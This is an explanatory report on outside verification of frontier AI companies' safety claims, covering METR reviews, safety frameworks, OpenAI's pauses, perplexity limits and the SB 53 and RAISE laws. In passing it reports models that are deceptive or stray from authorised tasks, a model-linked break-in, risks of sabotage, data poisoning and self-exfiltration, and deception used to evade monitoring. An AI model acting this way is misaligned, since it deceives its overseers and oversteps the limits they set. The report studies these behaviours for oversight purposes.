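Experts can judge things that a proof checker can't. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the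 earlier human work behind it. Lean could not have detected that fault because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whose ideas it uses.

A different panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had produced the results. Anthropic gave the results to several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day the results came out.

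This timing mattered because the main result sounds alarming. It is a quantum attack on the kind of mathematical structure used in two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In the simplest case, the computation it needs grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of one part of the code. Ignoring other factors and using base-2 logarithms, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises this from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas 2^*n* would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

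The panel explained that the standards were still safe for now because the factors ignored in that calculation are so large that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The designers of the standards also increase security by adding parts while keeping *n* fixed at 256, so the attack's slow growth in *n* does not directly help an attacker. CIRG expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new codes.

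Anthropic published the papers, so readers did not have to rely on CIRG alone. A day later, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) agreed on behalf of the security firm Trail of Bits that the attack did not break lattice cryptography. If the panel had played down a serious attack, it would have risked a quick public correction.

The panel was less able to judge what Anthropic had not found. The company said its models had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. That is reassuring only if the company tried hard to find one. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

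#### Weaknesses nobody has published

Outsiders can check far less about another set of discoveries. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

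Some indirect evidence suggests that the weaknesses are serious. Two competitors made the same claim, and the US government responded by urging a faster move to codes that don't have the problem. Both companies are also bringing forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do for publicity alone. But outsiders can't check the more reassuring parts of the statement, such as the claim that the public faces no immediate threat. They also can't check that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", because that depends on the dates.

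Secrecy is much easier to defend here than for a mathematical proof, because publishing an attack on codes now in use could expose private messages and bank transfers. The companies could still have included hashes of their findings in the statement, but they did not. Hashes would have let them prove later what they knew in December without helping an attacker now. The government could also ask cryptographers with security clearance to examine the findings and publish a short conclusion. The public would have to trust those experts without seeing the papers, but would no longer depend only on the companies and on officials who had worked with them.

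### Reading the company's full argument

A claim that a model is safe to use rests on a long argument rather than a single result such as a proof or an attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The public version has redactions, so ordinary readers can follow the argument but cannot see all the evidence for it.

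METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The models' limits are the part of the argument most likely to fail as Anthropic trains better ones, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

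Examples redacted from the published report led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have discovered this without a reviewer like METR to read the redacted material.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not look for evidence the company had left out. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR says it changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

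#### More access and more redaction

METR soon had much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported Anthropic's announcement on 15 October that six METR staff could now use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any right to stop the METR staff from publishing their risk analysis, though it can still redact non-public information.

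METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders can't judge whether all the redacted evidence fit that description, although METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

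METR and Anthropic disagreed publicly in one case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't settle for themselves whether the models had crossed it.

Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Such a statement helps readers tell a report missing a few details from one missing its main evidence.

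#### Who checks the reviewer

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

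METR does lack authority over Anthropic, since it can't stop the company from training or using a model. Its ties to the company are a reason for caution, but METR has criticised Anthropic in public more than once. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic then agreed to revise its report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see how METR's criticism changed after the company responded.

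A second reviewer with the same access would be a better safeguard than asking readers to decide how much METR's friendships affect its judgement. OpenAI's agreement with four outside groups could provide a second reviewer if more than one group sees the same evidence and each can publish its own conclusions.

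## Company rules for deciding what to test, announce and release

Outside reviewers can criticise a company's evidence, but the company still decides whether to continue a test, announce a result or release a model. Most leading AI companies have published rules for some of these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most severe risks from their most advanced models. These rules are worth most if companies have to follow them even when silence or delay costs money.

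### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

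OpenAI controls every step of its Preparedness Framework. Its own staff judge whether a model has reached a threshold and write the standard that the safeguards must meet. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

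Competition can also lead companies to loosen their rules. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Keeping its requirements unchanged would then cost OpenAI the most sales, since customers could switch to the less careful company. The clause can reasonably be defended because withholding an ability protects fewer people once another company sells it. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could weaken the rules at all of them.

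OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". Because the promise covers only "frontier" models, OpenAI had room to skip a safety report for GPT-4.1. The promise also doesn't cover models kept inside the company. However, if a model has reached High capability in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before staff can use it on a large scale.

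A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI will report an incident to the authorities if the law requires it, and will otherwise consider whether telling anyone outside is "advisable". The document covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI also promises to publish any important change to this framework within 30 days, with its reasons, so it can still weaken a rule but would find it harder to do so quietly.

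OpenAI has been revising its rules since August 2026. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

Some of the changes since then are technical. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards OpenAI described in November, says that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. An automatic stop is more binding than a written promise because nobody has to choose to delay work as a deadline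 approaches.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reached version 3 in February 2026. Under it, the company published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, on the day it announced the model. The report mainly covers internal use and considers six ways the model could do harm inside the company, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself elsewhere.

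Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. A company interested only in publicity would probably have left out these admissions on the day of a major announcement. But admitting this didn't require Anthropic to delay anything, and its staff were already using the model heavily.

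Anthropic removed passages from the public version if it expected them to help people misuse AI, or if they would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It marks cuts with footnotes that give the reason. For example, it cites the protection of intellectual property as its reason for removing material on how it checks its training environments.

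Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and technical employees can read the full text, and the company said it would also show it to some outside reviewers. It promised to ask every internal and outside reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate.

This procedure is sensible. Commercial redactions benefit Anthropic, so somebody else should judge whether the public loses more than the company gains. But Anthropic promised only to ask for the reviewers' comments, not to follow or publish them. Reviewers may also hold back objections, because employees would be criticising their employer and outsiders may want to be invited back. Anthropic could publish each reviewer's verdict without revealing the redacted text, for instance by saying that a reviewer accepted 14 redactions and thought two were excessive.

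METR got stronger terms for its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. These terms let readers know that evidence is missing, though they still can't judge that evidence.

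### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework against 65 criteria on a seven-step scale from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the subject) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A firm promise earned a higher score than a phrase such as "may consider".

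The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups. A company's overall score, such as Anthropic's 34%, is the average of its scores in the four groups. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| **OpenAI** | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
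| **Google DeepMind** | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| **Median of the 12** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best score on every criterion, combined** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row shows that a company that copied the best rule already in use on each subject would score 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the problem can't fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow rules that other industries have used for decades.

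Google DeepMind's framework covers a wider range of risks than any other in the comparison, but it relies heavily on optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which Google could follow without doing anything. The framework's low governance score is also a concern after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, when a promised safety report arrived three weeks late.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores well. They don't measure whether the rules are any good. A company could earn credit for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to matter. Anthropic's score is out of date because it refers to the previous version of its policy. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

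Stelling and colleagues also describe a case in which xAI seems to have loosened its rules to accommodate a model. A draft of the company's framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and the final framework that August omitted them. xAI may have had another reason to remove the thresholds, but a rule offers little protection if a company can remove it after building a model that breaks it.

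### Reviewing a finding before publication

Safety frameworks mostly concern models, but a company can also do damage by publishing a method or a result. In 2023 Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, looked at how biologists, computer security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous information, and proposed three practices for AI companies:

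- A review board with members from the company's safety and security teams would consider the risk of catastrophe.
- Researchers would complete a questionnaire about those risks before the company published a finding or shared a model.
- The company would store findings in a private repository that records the date of each one, and could then give access to particular people.

Their main reason for caution is that publishing is irreversible, while a company that keeps a finding secret can still publish it later. A mistaken publication also becomes more likely when several companies have the same finding. Suppose ten companies discover something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Review boards that halved each company's chance of error would reduce this to about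 40%, which is still high.

Companies and researchers often publish early because they want credit for being first. The dated private repository lets them prove the date of their work later, so they lose less by waiting. It could also have helped in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, although it would not have shown what OpenAI used to train its model. Somebody outside the company has to be able to vouch for the date, as with a published hash.

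Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals will sometimes conflict with a company's commercial interests. The board they propose would be better placed than a marketing team to notice danger, but its members would still be employees. If executives can overrule the board in private, it will probably stop only the announcements that the company had little interest in making.

### Employees who object

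In other high-risk industries, companies often have a senior executive in charge of risk and internal auditors who check whether staff follow the rules. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described such an executive in detail, and that seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who could veto a decision.

One remedy is to separate the people who evaluate a model from those who decide when to launch it. If a tester reports to the manager responsible for the launch date, that manager controls the tester's pay and has a reason to dislike bad news. A tester could instead report to a risk executive who has access to the board and can delay a launch. The chief executive might still be able to overrule the risk executive, but would have to do so in writing and give a reason. However, evaluators who work far from the engineers may not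 understand how the model works and may learn of problems late.

Employees who object also need protection, as METR recommended in 2025. The fears that staff described to Axios suggest that many employees have reason to object. Besides risking dismissal, an employee who thinks a launch is unsafe usually can't show outsiders the evidence without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and may own shares that would lose value if the launch were delayed. A company could let employees take confidential evidence to outside evaluators, as Anthropic did for METR's investigation of its security incidents. Whistleblower laws can add protection that doesn't depend on the employer's goodwill.

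### Two decisions that cost something

OpenAI made two decisions in 2026 that show how its rules work under commercial pressure.

#### The August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

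OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller tests. The company said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

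OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if a monitor raises a serious alarm and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This is an improvement on June, when the people on call saw no need to stop a test that later led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. If the models use 100 units of computing, the monitors use 20, which is a sixth of the total of 120. The monitors' share of a whole cluster is smaller still, because a cluster also does work that OpenAI doesn't monitor in this way.

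The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay while its rivals kept working. It is weaker evidence that the Preparedness Framework forced the pause. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Astra results and the break-in. Any company would have had reasons to pause after such an embarrassing accident, including the risk of lawsuits.

OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter controls, although its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the controls were those safeguards, but outsiders can't judge whether they were adequate. Astra was on sale by 11 September, less than five weeks after the first announcement.

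Outsiders also can't check how much OpenAI lost by pausing. The company gave no figure, and eWeek noted that it had not said when the largest run would resume. The run might have had to wait anyway, perhaps for computing power. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Android Authority reported that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. There is no evidence that a shortage caused the August pause, but a company short of computing power loses less by postponing a large training run.

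The announcement also brought OpenAI publicity. TIME covered it the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), and a reader could conclude from the story that OpenAI was being careful and that its next model was extraordinarily powerful.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The Science Media Centre collected experts' comments on the news for journalists in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

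This is better evidence of a binding rule than the August pause, because OpenAI cancelled a release planned for the following month over the model's own test results. The decision also went beyond the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, which concern what a model can do, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved.

The loss may still have been modest. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for an improvement. A deceptive model could also have driven customers away, in which case shelving it made commercial sense as well as being good safety practice.

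Outsiders can't see how badly the model failed, or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results. Shelving the model also removed the main occasion for publishing its results. OpenAI could publish a short report on any model it cancels for safety reasons, stating the tests, the scores, the pass marks and whether staff still use the model. Other companies would learn what to look for, and customers could check whether the next version had improved.

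### Limits for every company

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI make this argument for joint limits in an essay summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If several companies followed the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do before going further. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the essay as saying that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost".

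Employees of leading AI companies supported the idea in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written two essays with a similar title. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in the second he proposes laws that would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

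A joint limit needs a measure that companies can agree on. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

#### How perplexity works

Before reinforcement learning, a model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads four tokens of computer code, and the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these numbers:

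(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.83 here. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. This loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

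Loss has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power because companies keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, and these improvements show up in the loss. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company can also measure loss before the model has learned to use tools or follow instructions, which gives it an early warning.

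*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.51, so its first choice is always right. Another gives the right token a probability of 0.9 in eight cases out of ten, but only 0.4 in the other two, where a wrong token gets a higher probability. The second model has the lower perplexity, 1.31 against 1.96, even though its first choice is wrong in two cases out of ten.

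#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised Pachocki for sharing data that companies usually hide. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, most importantly that it does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

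| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but was well behind o3. Anthropic's own models show a smaller version of this effect, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

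A company facing a loss limit of 0.70 could therefore stop pretraining at 0.71 and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". The objection seems right for a limit on loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan wants to combine several measurements, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of its AI research AI does, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

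Companies can't compare their losses directly either, because each tests its models on its own code. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their average losses per token harder to compare. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.00, both have a total loss of 80. They predicted the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a simple correction for this. No formula can correct for testing on different private code, which may be easier to predict at one company than at another.

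#### A new contest

A shared measure could reduce the need for dramatic demonstrations, because a company could show its progress by publishing one number. But perplexity is hard to use in marketing, since few customers know whether 0.76 is good.

But investors and rivals can learn what it means, and OpenAI's publication was already a capability announcement. Mowshowitz saw a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in OpenAI's graph, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model that nobody outside the company could use. Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, which does look like a disadvantage for the company, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Investors could also see from the publication that OpenAI had something better on the way. Within two weeks Anthropic had published its own curve,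 and Mowshowitz had urged Google and other companies to publish theirs.

A company trying to impress investors wants to report a low loss, but under a binding limit, a company close to the limit would want to report a high one so that it could keep training. Either could get the number it wanted by testing on easier or harder code, without falsifying anything. An outside evaluator could prevent this by testing every company's pretrained models on the same secret code. Publishing the results on a fixed schedule would also stop companies from choosing when to announce their scores.

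According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provided for outside checks. Kaplan's reply proposed putting evaluators inside the companies. A shared limit could restrain companies when it costs them money if these evaluators measure perplexity, but companies that measure their own will probably treat it as another score to advertise.

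## Laws and agreements on disclosure

Companies can weaken their own rules, so California, New York and the European Union require some disclosures by law. Each law has to specify what a company must disclose, to whom and by when.

### More detail for governments than for the public

These laws use tiered disclosure. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposed one version, in which a company would at least tell the public whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, but could keep the exact score private. The company would give its methods and full results in confidence to a government body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would write a summary for the public. Government testers could also use the model, with and without its safeguards.

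Bowen and colleagues used four chatbots to show why a regulator needs tests both with and without safeguards. On about 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. The researchers then asked each model 39 openly dangerous questions. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and the other three complied with 10% to 15%.

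GPT-4o and o1 therefore had about the same knowledge, but GPT-4o was much more likely to provide it. A regulator who saw only the first test would have treated the two models alike. The experiment is only a rough illustration, because the researchers could not get versions without safeguards and instead used multiple-choice questions that the public versions rarely refuse.

One objection to tiered disclosure is that the public would learn too little to judge anything. Bowen and colleagues considered two possible thresholds for the chemistry score. Both o1 and GPT-4o would exceed a threshold of 60%, but none of the four models would exceed one of 80%. Readers who are told that a model "did not cross the threshold" therefore learn very little unless they know where the threshold is and who chose it. Companies can also be vague about what they tested. Meta reported that it found no "meaningful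 uplift" for malicious users from Llama 3.1, but did not make clear whether it tested the model with or without safeguards. Publishing the threshold and the version tested would fix both problems without helping criminals.

Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. An AI safety institute is at risk because it needs the companies' cooperation, hires from the same small group of experts as they do, and belongs to a government that may want its own country's companies to win. Confidential reports make capture harder to notice, because outsiders can't compare what the institute knew with what it did. Giving the same reports to a second body, such as a legislative committee, would help because that body could make the comparison.

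The reports could also leak, since an institute that holds test results from several companies is an obvious target for spies. Bowen and colleagues also warn that a company may have to build a version of its model without safeguards just for testing, which thieves could steal. They recommend strict limits on who can use it, but such limits can fail, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview. A leaked score does much less damage than leaked weights, so government testers could reduce the risk by working on the company's own machines.

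California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on such questions in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify". It called for companies to publish more about their models, and for outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers who could contradict the companies.

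### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

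#### What the public receives

California requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company includes it in the framework. This makes the promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

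When a company deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for outside involvement, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that there was none, leaving its results without independent verification.

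"Deploy" means making a model available to someone outside the company, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that only uses a model internally therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, however capable the model is.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to weigh a trade secret against the public's interest in knowing it, though Anthropic promises to do so in its own policy.

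#### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office. The public can't obtain them through a records request. The state government therefore gets information about models that the public may not know exist, but only in summary, without the methods and full results that Bowen and colleagues recommended.

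Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
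- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, only deception can count as an incident before anyone suffers harm, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This leaves out many of the failures that companies reported in 2026. Nobody is known to have been injured in the break-in at Hugging Face, so whether the law covered it would probably depend on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke deception.

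From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with combined, anonymised details of the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

#### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how the company manages that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so it could apply to a company that falsely advertised its model as catastrophically dangerous, but it does not cover an inflated score in mathematics.

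Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager, and the company can't punish them for it. Large developers must also let them report problems anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows in a lawsuit that reporting contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

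The list of recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee whose job does not involve these risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, even if she sees the same problem as a colleague whose job does.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. The lawsuit could still hurt the company more than the fine.

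### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026.

The final version of New York's law closely follows California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York copied California's requirements for a safety framework, including the definition of catastrophic risk, and added a similar transparency report. Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that the main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that already complies in California should therefore have little extra to publish.

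New York is stricter about timing. When Hochul signed the law, her office said companies would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's Department of Financial Services also gets broad power to write and enforce further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power could matter more than the law's current text, because the department could add detail as models change without waiting for legislators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as in California.

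#### Whether Washington can override the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order as part of a growing conflict between the states and Washington. The order did not repeal California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which stand unless an agency wins in court or Congress overrides them. SB 53 had been in force for almost three months when Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act.

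SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California accept incident reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as its own.
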